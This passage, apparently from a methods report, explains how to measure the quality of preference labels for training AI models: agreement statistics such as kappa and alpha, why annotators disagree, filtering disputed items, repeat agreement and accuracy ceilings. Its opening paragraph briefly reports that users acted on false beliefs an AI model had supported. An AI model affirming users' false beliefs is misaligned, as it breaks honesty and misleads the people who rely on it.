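A company could ask a random sample of users about an earlier answer days or weeks later, with wording such as "Looking back, did this help?". It would need to remind them what the answer was and record who didn't reply. The later label can also be wrong, because a good decision can turn out badly by chance and people don't always discover that an answer misled them. Sharma and colleagues looked at users who had acted on false beliefs that Claude had supported, for example by confronting supposed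 conspirators, and found that most still held those beliefs. These users would probably still give a positive rating later, so a company also needs someone else to check the facts.

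## What does agreement between annotators measure?

Developers usually have no correct answers to check their preference labels against, so they often have several people judge the same items and count how often the labels match. The match rate only estimates how likely another annotator is to give the same label. It isn't a grade for the whole dataset, though it's easy to read as one. It also doesn't show why people agreed or disagreed, or whether a label is right about the person it describes.

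### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement, $p_o$, is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. Some of these matches happen by chance. Two annotators who each flip a coin to choose between two labels will agree half the time, and two who each pick A 90% of the time without reading anything will agree 82% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for lucky matches. It applies when two annotators sort the same items into categories:

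$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_c p_{1c}\, p_{2c}$$

Here $p_{1c}$ and $p_{2c}$ are the shares of items that each annotator puts in category $c$. Chance agreement, $p_e$, is how often they would match if each assigned categories at random in those shares. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance.

Suppose two annotators compare answers from a new and an old model on 100 questions. In both cases below they agree 70 times.

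| | Balanced choices | Lopsided choices |
|---|---|---|
| Both prefer the new model | 40 | 65 |
| Both prefer the old model | 30 | 5 |
| Only the first annotator prefers the new model | 15 | 15 |
| Only the second annotator prefers the new model | 15 | 15 |
| Raw agreement | 70% | 70% |
| Chance agreement | 50.5% | 68% |
| Kappa | 0.39 | 0.06 |

With balanced choices, each annotator prefers the new model 55% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505 and kappa is 0.195/0.495, or 0.39. With lopsided choices, each prefers it 80% of the time. Chance agreement is then 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and kappa is 0.02/0.32, or 0.06.

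The difference comes from the questions on which someone preferred the old model. In the lopsided case, each annotator chose it 20 times and they coincided on 5 questions, when chance alone would give 4. In the balanced case, they coincided on 30, compared with about 20 by chance. (With only 100 questions, neither kappa is precise. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 0.21 to 0.57 and from −0.15 to 0.27.)

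Kappa for preference comparisons also depends on what the two categories are. If the developer shuffles the answers and records "left" or "right" instead of "new" or "old", both annotators will choose each side about half the time. Chance agreement falls to about 50%, and kappa becomes about 0.40 in both cases, even though the annotators' preferences are the same. With "new" and "old", kappa measures whether the annotators agree about which questions are exceptions to the new model's general lead, while with "left" and "right" it also counts their agreement about the lead itself. Anyone who reports kappa for comparisons should therefore say which categories they used.

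Real data can show the same effect. *BLUEPRINT Rebuilding a Legacy* (2026), a study of search in engineering documents, reports two pairs of raters. The first pair gave the same relevance grade 76.7% of the time and the second 77.2%, but their kappas were 0.51 and 0.36. These figures imply chance agreement of about 52% for the first pair and 64% for the second.

A low kappa can also mean that one annotator is stricter than the other. The two chatbot filters that Kraus and Kroll compared agreed on 87% of 7,795 questions, but their kappa was 0.09. One filter flagged 1,052 questions. The other flagged 87, and the stricter filter also flagged 64 of those. Even if the stricter filter had flagged all 87, kappa would have been about 0.13. The filters differed mostly in how many questions they flagged, and much less in which questions they were most likely to flag.

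Gwet's AC1, one of the alternative corrections reviewed in *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), estimates less chance agreement as choices become more lopsided. It gives 0.41 for the balanced case above and 0.56 for the lopsided one, which reverses their order. Any corrected figure is therefore best reported with raw agreement and the share of each label. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) includes raw agreement because safety judges may answer "no" to nearly everything.

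### Krippendorff's alpha

Cohen's kappa can't handle a study in which 80 people each judge a few of the items. Fleiss' kappa allows more than two annotators, but it needs the same number of labels for every item. Krippendorff's alpha has neither restriction, and it can treat some disagreements as worse than others:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between two labels for the same item, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between two labels drawn at random from the whole dataset. For plain categories, the disagreement is 0 if two labels match and 1 if they don't. For a five-point scale, researchers often use the squared distance between labels, so "A much better" and "A slightly better" differ by 1, while "A much better" and "B much better" differ by 16.

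Alpha is 0.40 for the balanced case above and 0.07 for the lopsided one. For two annotators with complete data, alpha is close to Cohen's kappa but not equivalent to it, because alpha pools both annotators' labels when estimating chance agreement. James treats the two as equivalent in this case.

Kraus and Kroll used alpha for their survey about blocked questions, because each participant saw only ten of the 50, and got 0.21. The participants were judging whether questions called for subjective or value-based answers, and reasonable people can differ about that. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that kappas above 0.6 are generally acceptable and those above 0.8 are strong, by which 0.21 would be a failure. James notes that researchers don't universally accept such thresholds. They make most sense for tasks with a right answer. A dataset about taste might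 have to leave out the questions on which tastes differ to reach 0.8.

### Why people disagree

The same level of agreement can have very different causes. Suppose everyone in a study has the same preferences, but each person clicks the wrong answer 18% of the time. Two annotators will then agree on about 70% of comparisons, because they are either both right or both wrong:

$$0.82^2 + 0.18^2 \approx 0.70$$

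Now suppose nobody makes mistakes, but 18% of annotators always want the opposite of what the others do. Two randomly chosen annotators again agree 70% of the time on average. Agreement is also 70% if everyone has the same tastes but 18% of annotators think "helpful" means "brief" while the rest think it means "thorough", and the two readings always favour different answers.

The average can't separate these cases, but the individual labels may contain clues.

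| Cause | What to look for | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Someone disagrees with others even on easy items | Check that person's work |
| Unclear instructions | Disagreement clusters on one type of item | Rewrite the instructions |
| Different readings of a word | People disagree on "helpful" but agree on narrower questions | Define the word or split the question |
| Different tastes | The same people side together, and their reasons differ | Keep the disagreement |

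These clues aren't conclusive. Asking people to repeat their judgments helps separate random errors from stable tastes, but it can't distinguish a stable taste from a consistent misreading.

In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a non-expert and a professional annotation team labelled the same 90 items from paper abstracts and agreed on the outcome with a kappa of only 0.17. Unclear categories probably explain much of the disagreement. The paper proposes using fewer labels, defining them by conditions annotators can check, and requiring sufficient agreement between people before scoring an automatic judge against them. These changes are sensible when the labels are supposed to record facts.

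An everyday word in a rating question can cover several qualities. Qiu and colleagues asked annotators how similar two chatbot answers were, and later asked separately about meaning and form. One pair scored 2 out of 5 for overall similarity, 3 for meaning and 1 for form. Across 90 pairs, meaning and form each independently predicted the overall score, though meaning mattered more. Two annotators could therefore agree on both meaning and form and still give different overall scores because they weighted the two differently. The word "helpful" probably covers even more qualities than "similar" does.

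*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that developers too readily interpret disagreement between annotators as a difference in values. A personalised model may be the answer if people want different things, but if they understood the question differently, the developer should fix the question first. Otherwise, the model will learn to personalise its answers based on a misunderstanding.

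### When high agreement misleads

Annotators can also agree because they make the same mistake, as the outsiders who judged gratitude in the customer-service chats probably did. James notes that tight deadlines can raise agreement because people in a hurry make superficial judgments. For example, if two hurried annotators both just pick the longer answer, they will agree very well.

Language models are especially likely to share errors. Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another, using datasets with 100 human labels per item. Together, the nine models provided only about as much information as two independent judges. Agreement among eight of them is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among eight independent judges.

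High agreement can also come from the choice of items. Researchers who drop every question on which annotators disagree will have perfect agreement on the rest, however the annotators chose their answers.

### Should disputed items be removed?

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) had a good reason to remove disputed cases from *BenchPreS*, which tests whether chatbots ignore a user's stored preferences when those preferences don't suit the situation, for example by leaving jokes out of a letter to a court clerk. Three annotators judged whether each preference suited each situation, and the researchers kept only the cases where all three agreed, which were 94.3% of the candidates.

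The researchers had also narrowed the set before that, from 49 situations to 39, by leaving out those in which appropriateness could depend on personal or cultural interpretation, such as negotiating shared responsibilities with an ex-partner. The 94.3% therefore measures agreement on situations they had selected partly for being clear.

The filter makes sense for this benchmark. Whether an emoji belongs in a letter to a tax agent depends mostly on a shared convention, which the user's fondness for emojis doesn't change. Because the filter removes doubtful cases, a model that fails the test has probably made a real mistake. But the three annotators co-wrote the paper, and their unanimity is only indirect evidence of what court clerks and tax agents think. The benchmark also can't test whether a chatbot recognises a doubtful case and asks the user, which may be the most useful response.

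The same filter does much more damage if the aim is to learn individual preferences. Suppose a share $p$ of users prefer answer A, and the developer asks three of them at random. The chance that all three agree is

$$p^3 + (1-p)^3$$

| Users who prefer the more popular answer | Chance that the question passes the filter |
|---|---|
| 50% | 25% |
| 70% | 37% |
| 90% | 73% |
| 95% | 86% |

If a dataset starts with equal numbers of questions on which users split evenly and questions on which 95% of users agree, only about 23% of the questions that pass will be evenly split. Those questions are also misleading, because the dataset records a unanimous answer that half of users would reject. A model could score very well on the remaining questions without any information about individual users. PersonaFeedback also dropped disputed pairs, so it has the same problem.

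Other researchers keep disputed items but still treat disagreement as a defect. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) asked trained in-house experts and hired members of the public to compare 209 pairs of answers. The two groups agreed 70% of the time, and the researchers describe such disagreement as an obstacle to training reward models. Many of the questions involved mathematics, logic or general knowledge, where an expert can often show that one answer is wrong.

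However, the groups chose opposite answers in only 4.5% of cases. In another 25.5%, one group thought an answer was better and the other called it a tie. Most of the disagreement was therefore about whether a difference was worth counting. This matters to a developer who records ties, but much less to one who only wants to know which answer is worse.

Yan and colleagues also report that AI annotators, based mainly on GPT-4, agreed with the experts 64% of the time, which they present as a drop from the public's 70%. But the 64% comes from 85 examples chosen to focus on cases where the experts and the public had disagreed. On a random sample, the AI annotators might have agreed with the experts more often than the public did.

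### Agreement within and between groups

If different groups want different things, people should agree more with members of their own group than with outsiders. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, turned this idea into a group association index:

$$\text{index} = \frac{\text{agreement within the group}}{\text{agreement between the group and everyone else}}$$

Researchers can use alpha for the top of the fraction and cross-replication reliability for the bottom. Cross-replication reliability works like alpha but compares only people from different groups. If older users have an alpha of 0.45 among themselves and a cross-replication reliability of 0.30 with younger users, the index is 1.5. A value near 1 means the grouping explains little of the disagreement. A value below 1 means members agree more with outsiders than with each other.

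The ratio alone can mislead, because 0.03 divided by 0.02 is also 1.5, even though hardly anyone agrees at those levels. Researchers should report both levels of agreement with the ratio. They can also find each group's most popular answer to every question and measure how often the two match. This doesn't replace the other measures, because groups can have the same favourite on every question and still contain minorities of very different sizes.

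Ordinary significance tests don't suit such data, because one strict rater affects many items at once. Prabhakaran and colleagues instead repeatedly shuffle the demographic details among raters, leaving each rater's labels in place, and recalculate the measure each time. If very few shuffles give a value as extreme as the original, the group difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Testing 20 groups at the usual 5% level would still produce about one false alarm on average, so they also report results corrected for multiple tests.

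The grouping may be wrong. Prabhakaran and colleagues cite a study in which safety ratings differed little by ethnicity or gender alone, but differed between combinations of the two. Zhang (2025), in *Proposal*, describes conflicting results on toxic comments. In one study, real demographic groups predicted people's labels no better than randomly assigned groups, while another found a link between background and labels. A small index for age and gender therefore doesn't show that everyone has the same taste, because people may differ in ways that nobody recorded.

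Some quality checks can also penalise raters from a minority group. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024) uses CrowdTruth, which scores raters by how well they agree with others, while allowing for ambiguous items. If nine in ten raters come from one group, a careful rater from the other group may score low just because of their group.

### Do the groups read the question alike?

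A high group index doesn't show whether the groups have different tastes or understand the question differently. Survey researchers investigate this with tests for differential item functioning. To test one question, they match people from different groups who answer the rest of the questionnaire similarly, then check whether the matched people still answer that question differently.

Suppose younger and older users agree about which answers are accurate, clear and polite, but disagree about which are helpful. The two groups may understand "helpful" differently, or they may understand it the same way but value different qualities, which would be a real difference in preference. The test identifies the question that needs attention, but the researchers then have to ask some participants what they took "helpful" to mean.

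Another method is to model the raters and the questions separately. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies a model named after the statistician Georg Rasch to ratings of comments. In its usual form, the model is

$$\log \frac{P(\text{response } k)}{P(\text{response } k-1)} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

Here $\theta_n$ is how strongly comment $n$ shows the property, such as hatefulness, and $\delta_i$ is how hard it is to agree with survey question $i$. $\alpha_j$ is the severity of rater $j$, and $\tau_k$ is the extra step needed to move from one response to the next, for example from "agree" to "strongly agree". If an average rater is equally likely to choose either response, a rater who is one unit more severe will choose "strongly agree" over "agree" 27% of the time.

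Adjusting for raters' severity lets researchers compare comments fairly even if strict raters judged some and lenient raters judged others. The adjustment requires each question to work the same way for all raters. If one group still answers a question differently after the adjustment, that question doesn't meet the requirement.

The model suits differences in strictness better than differences in taste. A strict rater gives every answer a lower score, while someone with the opposite taste ranks the answers in the reverse order. Under the model, that reversal would count as a poor fit to the shared scale, but a developer who wants to personalise answers needs to keep it.

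### More items or more raters?

A developer with money for 1,000 labels could ask one person about each of 1,000 items or 20 people about each of 50. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) tested such choices with simulations based on five existing sets of labels. The simulations compared two models, A and B. Model A's answers had the same spread as the human labels, while model B's were partly random. The researchers looked for the smallest number of labels that could reliably show that A was better.

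They scored the models in several ways. Accuracy measures whether a model's most common answer matches the most common human label. Total variation measures how far the model's full spread of answers is from the human spread, with 0 being a perfect match. If people split 60 to 40 and a model always gives the majority answer, its accuracy is perfect, but its total variation is |1 − 0.6| + |0 − 0.4| = 0.8.

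The table shows the smallest sufficient budget at a moderate noise level and the number of raters per item that gave the clearest result at that budget.

| Items | Labels needed for accuracy | Raters per item | Labels needed for total variation | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic social media comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive posts, rated in 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |

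Extra raters didn't help accuracy here, partly because they left less money for other items. Voting also hid model B's faults, because the researchers gave each model as many answers per item as there were raters, and with enough answers, B's most common one was usually right despite the noise. Many raters were necessary for accuracy only on a set of job-related tweets with 12 categories, where a few votes often aren't enough to show which category is most popular.

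Korn and Welty (2026) summarize this work in *Building better AI benchmarks*. They conclude that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, that capturing the range of opinion often takes more than ten, and that about 1,000 labels can be enough if the developer divides them well. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues also challenge the habit of judging reliability from only a few responses per item.

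The advice to use more than ten raters is reasonable, but the most extreme designs in the table aren't. With 140 raters per item, a budget of 1,000 labels covers only about seven items. Seven items can be enough in a simulation that draws every item from the same distribution, but they can't represent everything people ask a chatbot. The researchers also hadn't checked their results by collecting new data.

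The simulations also treated the labels as if different people had rated each item. In practice, the same people usually rate many items, and a strict rater shifts all those ratings in the same direction. Ignoring this makes results look more certain than they are. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) corrected the problem by resampling raters as well as items. For the toxic comments, where the same people had rated batches of 20, the number of labels needed for accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. For chatbot safety, the best number of raters for two measures of the spread of opinion rose from 40 to 100.

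For preference labels, how many raters to assign to each question depends on what the developer wants to know. Using many questions with one or two raters each makes sense for finding out which of two models most people prefer, while measuring how divided people are takes fewer questions and more raters per question.

Neither design works for a user's own question, because extra raters can only add third-party labels. A study of users' own questions can instead include a small set of shared questions that all participants answer for themselves. Community Alignment does this on a large scale with its overlapping judgments.

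### What a dataset should report

A dataset's documentation should state how many items have labels from more than one person, how many people judged each one, and how the researchers chose those items. The selection method matters because agreement on a random sample means something different from agreement on items that looked difficult. If the researchers removed disputed items, they should report the agreement measured before the removal and, if possible, publish the removed items separately.

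Developers should also report agreement separately for each type of item. Suppose half the questions are factual, with 90% agreement, and half concern tone, with 50%. Overall agreement is 70%, which describes neither half. If annotators choose between two answers and pick each equally often, kappa is 0.8 for the factual questions and 0 for tone. The factual labels are probably usable as they are, but the developer needs to find out whether anything went wrong with the tone labels and, if so, what. Each figure should come with a confidence interval, since dividing the data leaves fewer labels of each type.

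The individual labels are the most important data to publish, because a majority label doesn't show whether the vote was 3–0 or 2–1. Each annotator's labels should carry the same anonymous code across items, so that others can check whether the same people keep disagreeing. If those codes would make participants too easy to identify, researchers can still publish how many people chose each answer.

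## How stable are one person's answers, and how accurate can a prediction of them be?

Showing someone the same choices twice helps separate their mistakes from their tastes. Their repeat agreement is the share of choices they answer the same way both times. It also helps show how well any model could predict their labels.

### Asking the same person again

The 68.0% repeat agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* combines strong and slight preferences. When the ten participants had first called an answer "much better", they chose it again three days later in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%), compared with 17 of 29 (58.6%) when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers therefore tested their reward model only on strong preferences. "About the same" on the second occasion counted as a mismatch, so participants didn't necessarily reverse their choice in the other 32% of cases.

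Qiu and colleagues found more stable answers when they asked eight annotators to rate how similar two chatbot responses were on a five-point scale. Each annotator rated three pairs a second time, at least 12 items later and with the responses swapped. Out of 24 repeats, they gave the same rating 16 times for overall similarity, 19 times for meaning and 18 times for form. No rating changed by more than one point. Different annotators came within one point of each other only 78% to 84% of the time. This suggests that annotators disagreed partly because each used the scale in their own consistent way. However, the study measured similarity ratings rather than preferences, and the repeats came soon enough for annotators to remember their first ratings.

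In a much larger study of moral choices, *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their details shuffled. The researchers analysed 404 people who completed at least three sessions. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) used a similar design, repeating such questions in ten sessions over two weeks, but each of its studies had fewer than 50 participants.

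Participants departed from their own most common answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice. They were most consistent when seven of the eight details favoured the same patient. These percentages measure departures from a person's usual answer, whereas the memory study's 32% mismatch compares answers given on two occasions. Someone who gives their usual answer 80% of the time will give the same answer on two occasions only 68% of the time. A 20% departure rate is high, since even someone who answered six times by flipping a coin would depart from their most common answer only about 34% of the time.

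### From repeat agreement to an accuracy ceiling

Suppose someone has a settled preference in every comparison but records the wrong answer with probability $e$, independently each time. Their two answers match if both are right or both are wrong, so repeat agreement is

$$r = (1-e)^2 + e^2$$

A model that knew all of this person's settled preferences would match a recorded label whenever the person hadn't made a mistake, which happens with probability $1-e$. That is the accuracy ceiling. Solving the first equation gives

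$$\text{ceiling} = 1-e = \frac{1+\sqrt{2r-1}}{2}$$

| Choices in the memory study | Repeat agreement | Implied error rate | Accuracy ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 68.0% | 20% | 80% |
| "Much better" | 73.9% | 15% | 85% |
| "Slightly better" | 58.6% | 29% | 71% |

The ceiling on prediction accuracy is higher than repeat agreement because the person can make a mistake in either of their two answers, while a prediction has to match only one. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes its model's 72.8% accuracy on strong preferences as approaching the 73.9% repeat agreement. By this calculation, the model was about 12 points below its ceiling.

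The calculation assumes that mistakes are equally likely in every comparison. Suppose instead that a person always gives the same answer to half of the comparisons and guesses on the rest. Repeat agreement is then 75%, and the best possible model is also right 75% of the time, although the formula gives a ceiling of 85%. In general, if errors are independent and the person is never more likely to be wrong than right, the ceiling lies between the two figures:

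$$r \le \text{ceiling} \le \frac{1+\sqrt{2r-1}}{2}$$

For the strong preferences, the limit on the model's accuracy is somewhere between 74%, which is the repeat agreement, and 85%. The model could have been close to that limit or well below it.

The 80% ceiling also depends on other assumptions. If participants remembered a fifth of their first answers and repeated them, agreement on the rest was only 60%, and the ceiling drops to 72%. If they had really changed their minds about a tenth of the comparisons, it rises to 84%, because some mismatches weren't mistakes. Ties also raise the ceiling, to about 89% for choices that pick a side, if people choose "about the same" 15% of the time regardless of the pair.

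The small sample adds more uncertainty. If all 75 repeats were independent, the 95% confidence interval for repeat agreement would run from about 57% to 77%, which corresponds to accuracy ceilings between 68% and 87% under the equal-error formula. But the repeats came from only ten people, so the true uncertainty is greater.

### Separating error from taste

Repeat agreement can also help to explain disagreement between people. Suppose two people each record their own preferences correctly 90% of the time, and their true preferences agree on 60% of items. Their labels match if they agree and make an even number of mistakes between them, or if they disagree and exactly one of them makes a mistake:

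$$0.60 \times 0.82 + 0.40 \times 0.18 \approx 56\%$$

Each person repeats their own answers 82% of the time, but different people's answers match 56% of the time. The gap suggests that they want different things, because people with the same preferences and the same error rate would match each other as often as they match themselves.

Researchers can also work backwards. If two people's labels match at a rate $M$, and their repeat agreements are $r_1$ and $r_2$, their true agreement $T$ is given by

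$$2T - 1 = \frac{2M-1}{\sqrt{(2r_1-1)(2r_2-1)}}$$

This is a version of Spearman's correction, which psychologists use to estimate how strongly two things are related when the measurements of both contain errors.

| Two people's labels match | Each person repeats their own answer | True agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 100% |
| 70% | 82% | 81% |
| 70% | 100% | 70% |

Repeats can therefore distinguish cases that have the same observed agreement. But the correction is very sensitive to sampling error when samples are small. If two users matched 56% of the time and their repeat agreement was between 57% and 77%, their true agreement could be anywhere from 93% down to 61%.

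The formula also assumes that people's mistakes are independent. If two users both click on the longer answer without reading, it will count their shared habit as a shared preference.

Without repeated labels from the same person, it is easy to mistake agreement between people for a limit on a model's accuracy. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes 5,651 comparisons between research reports, each labelled by three experts. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, which the paper treats as a practical upper bound on a model's accuracy. It concludes that its own model, at 65.7%, had closed most of the gap to that bound.

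The ceiling is at least 71.4%. A model that doesn't know which expert is answering does best by predicting the more popular choice, and by the same inequality as before, its accuracy against a single expert is between 71.4% and 83%. This range holds whether the experts disagreed because of mistakes or taste. A model that learned individual experts' tastes could do better.

Averaging several people's labels widens the gap between human agreement and the ceiling on prediction accuracy. In one simulation in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026), agreement between markers was 0.68 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But agreement between the markers' average and the essays' true scores was 0.89, because averaging cancelled out many of the individual errors.

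### Agents built from interviews

Some researchers divide a model's accuracy by people's consistency when they answer the same questions twice. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach. An AI voice interviewer talked to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. A language model then used each transcript to predict that person's answers to survey questions. Participants answered the questions themselves, then answered them again two weeks later.

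The project first became known for a figure of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this meant the agents were 85% as accurate as the participants' own second answers, not that they got 85% of the answers right. The current version of the project uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and gives the raw figures for 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US opinion survey. The last two columns below are calculated from those figures.

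| Basis of the prediction | Correct answers | Relative to repeat agreement | Share of the gap closed between the most common answer and repeat agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35.0% | 44% | Below zero |
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The participant, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

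The ratio doesn't show how well a model can do without knowing anything about the individual. Predicting the most common answer for everyone scores 75%, so an agent that scores 87% closes only about half of the gap between that baseline and 100%. This is still a real improvement, especially compared with using demographics, which added almost nothing.

The ratio of a model's accuracy to participants' repeat agreement can exceed 100%. These questions often have more than two options, so two mistaken answers are less likely to match. If errors are independent, repeat agreement of 79.5% means the highest possible accuracy is anywhere between 79.5% and 89%. The ratio can also be high for questions that people answer inconsistently. If participants repeat their answers to a question only 50% of the time, a model that is right 50% of the time scores 100%.

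Spearman's correction gives a better idea of how much the agents still miss. On questions with ordered answers, the correlation between participants' answers and those of the agents that used both interviews and surveys was 0.64. It rose to 0.74 after Park and colleagues corrected for inconsistency in both the participants' and the agents' answers. It would have risen to 1 if inconsistency had been the only reason the answers differed.

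The agents' success also depended on the task. In economic games with real money, agents given interview and survey data had an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 for agents given demographics and 0.28 for predicting the average choice. When participants played again two weeks later, their own error was 0.21. So people were fairly consistent in the games, but the interview and survey data didn't help the model predict their choices.

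Interviews may help predict a person's answer most when the person has already said something close to it. The interviews contained the answer to about one in ten of the scored survey questions and a basis for inferring it for another four in ten. A two-hour conversation about someone's life may be much less useful for predicting whether they would prefer a list of pros and cons or a suggestion to talk to family.

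### Answers without a settled preference

The calculations so far assume that each answer reflects a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should test this assumption before they combine people's labels or train personalised models on them.

Their argument draws on two older lines of research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that, on several issues, people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related. Converse thought many respondents had no opinion but answered anyway. Later researchers suggested that such people answer to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant, and found that answers change a lot when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option.

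The psychologist Paul Slovic and others argued that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, using whatever considerations come to mind. This would explain why people sometimes choose A over B but rate B higher, and why describing a treatment as having a "90% survival rate" or a "10% mortality rate" can lead to different medical choices.

Ghafouri and colleagues combine these ideas to distinguish four kinds of response. Their examples come from PRISM, where the same person had scored the same chatbot answer more than once.

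| Kind of response | Example | What they recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no preference behind the answer | A greeting in reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: formed on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Ask in a better way and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact: the task went wrong | A reply that only repeated the user's message scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
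| Genuine preference, perhaps not fully settled | A reply agreeing with a political judgment scored 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

Researchers can test whether a person's answers are consistent by repeating an item later, rewording it without changing its meaning, reversing the order of the answers, or asking about several items that involve the same value. Large changes when the exact item is repeated suggest that the person has no real opinion on it (a non-attitude), while changes when it is reworded suggest that the person formed the preference while answering (a constructed preference).

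In PRISM, the researchers found 44 cases in which a person's scores for the same answer differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These proportions don't show how common each kind is in the dataset, because the researchers looked only at inconsistent scores. They also used their own judgment to decide whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about each item.

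Another possible explanation for the greeting is that its score depended on the replies shown with it. PRISM participants rated up to four opening replies side by side, and the same greeting may deserve a higher score next to three worse replies. In that case, the person did have a preference, but the slider score was a poor measure of it.

The evidence on wording comes from PluriHarms, a dataset of 100 people's ratings of how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. When the same person rated two requests that the researchers considered equivalent, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person rated two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and 0. However, the average rating also fell from 80 to 65 between these two requests, so annotators may have seen a difference in meaning that the researchers didn't.

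### Weak preferences and changing minds

A person who gives different answers to the same question may still have a preference. If someone picks answer A 75% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula treats this as a modest preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this interpretation for many constructed preferences, but object that it can't distinguish a weak preference from no preference, or from answers that depend on irrelevant wording or order.

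This objection is strongest when a developer has only one answer from each person. If the developer repeats the question several times, varying the order and wording, someone with a weak preference for A should consistently choose it more often than B, while someone with no preference should split roughly evenly. The developer can then train a reward model on all the answers. Training on three choices of A and one of B makes the model predict a small gap, whereas dropping the B makes it predict that the person always chooses A.

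It is hard to tell whether someone changed their mind or their answer varied by chance, as the kidney study shows. Keswani and colleagues found that participants were less consistent on choices they found difficult, when they considered more details and when they took longer to decide. They conclude that the changes weren't just random noise. But random choice would also make people less consistent on difficult choices, because they are most likely to switch when two options seem almost equally good.

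A lasting shift in one direction would be better evidence of real change. The researchers trained a separate model on each person's choices in each session, and found that models from sessions further apart in time agreed slightly less (a correlation of −0.12 between elapsed time and agreement). Some participants relied on fewer details in later sessions, either because they had worked out what mattered to them or perhaps because they were tired and looking for a shortcut. A developer would want to follow the change in the first case and ignore it in the second, but can't tell from the choices alone which case it is.

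### How to check consistency

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of the items, with at least 20 other items between the two showings and preferably in a different session. On a project that costs $5,000 for 10,000 labels, repeating 5% would cost another $250.

Repeating 5% of the items takes little extra work and is suitable for estimating a dataset's overall accuracy ceiling, but it gives little information about any one person. Participants in the memory study judged only 15 pairs each, so 5% would give less than one repeat per person. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator to estimate individual consistency. Even with 20, someone whose true repeat agreement is 80% could easily score anywhere from 65% to 95%.

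Another way to check consistency is to look for circular preferences, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, points out that this test doesn't require anyone to judge the same pair twice. It therefore costs less and gives people less time to get tired and relax their standards.

However, the test isn't very sensitive. If a person must choose one answer each time, six of the eight possible patterns for three answers contain no circle, so random clicking passes 75% of the time. Under the simple error model, someone who is wrong 20% of the time would produce a circle in 16% of triples, compared with 25% for random clicks. With repeated pairs, the mismatch rates are 32% and 50%, which are easier to tell apart. Amidei considers the method unsuitable for forced choices and less appropriate for broad questions such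 as overall quality, where a user might sensibly prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for clarity, and C to A for tone.

### Should inconsistent annotators be removed?

Removing people who give unstable answers should improve the data if those answers are mostly noise, but it can also change which requests are judged harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues divided the PluriHarms annotators into a more consistent and a less consistent half, and the more consistent half rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average. They also report that, when groups of five decided by majority vote whether a request was harmful, filtering out the inconsistent annotators changed the verdict in 18.6% of cases.

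The result shows that such a filter can change a dataset's verdicts, but it doesn't show that the new verdicts are better. Here the researchers measured inconsistency by comparing how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied across randomly chosen requests. They didn't use repeated answers. Someone could therefore count as inconsistent for reasonably judging one privacy request harmless and another dangerous.

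Some of the changes may also come simply from having different people vote, since using only the less consistent half changed the verdict on 11 requests, compared with 17 for the more consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether this kind of filtering improves reward models.

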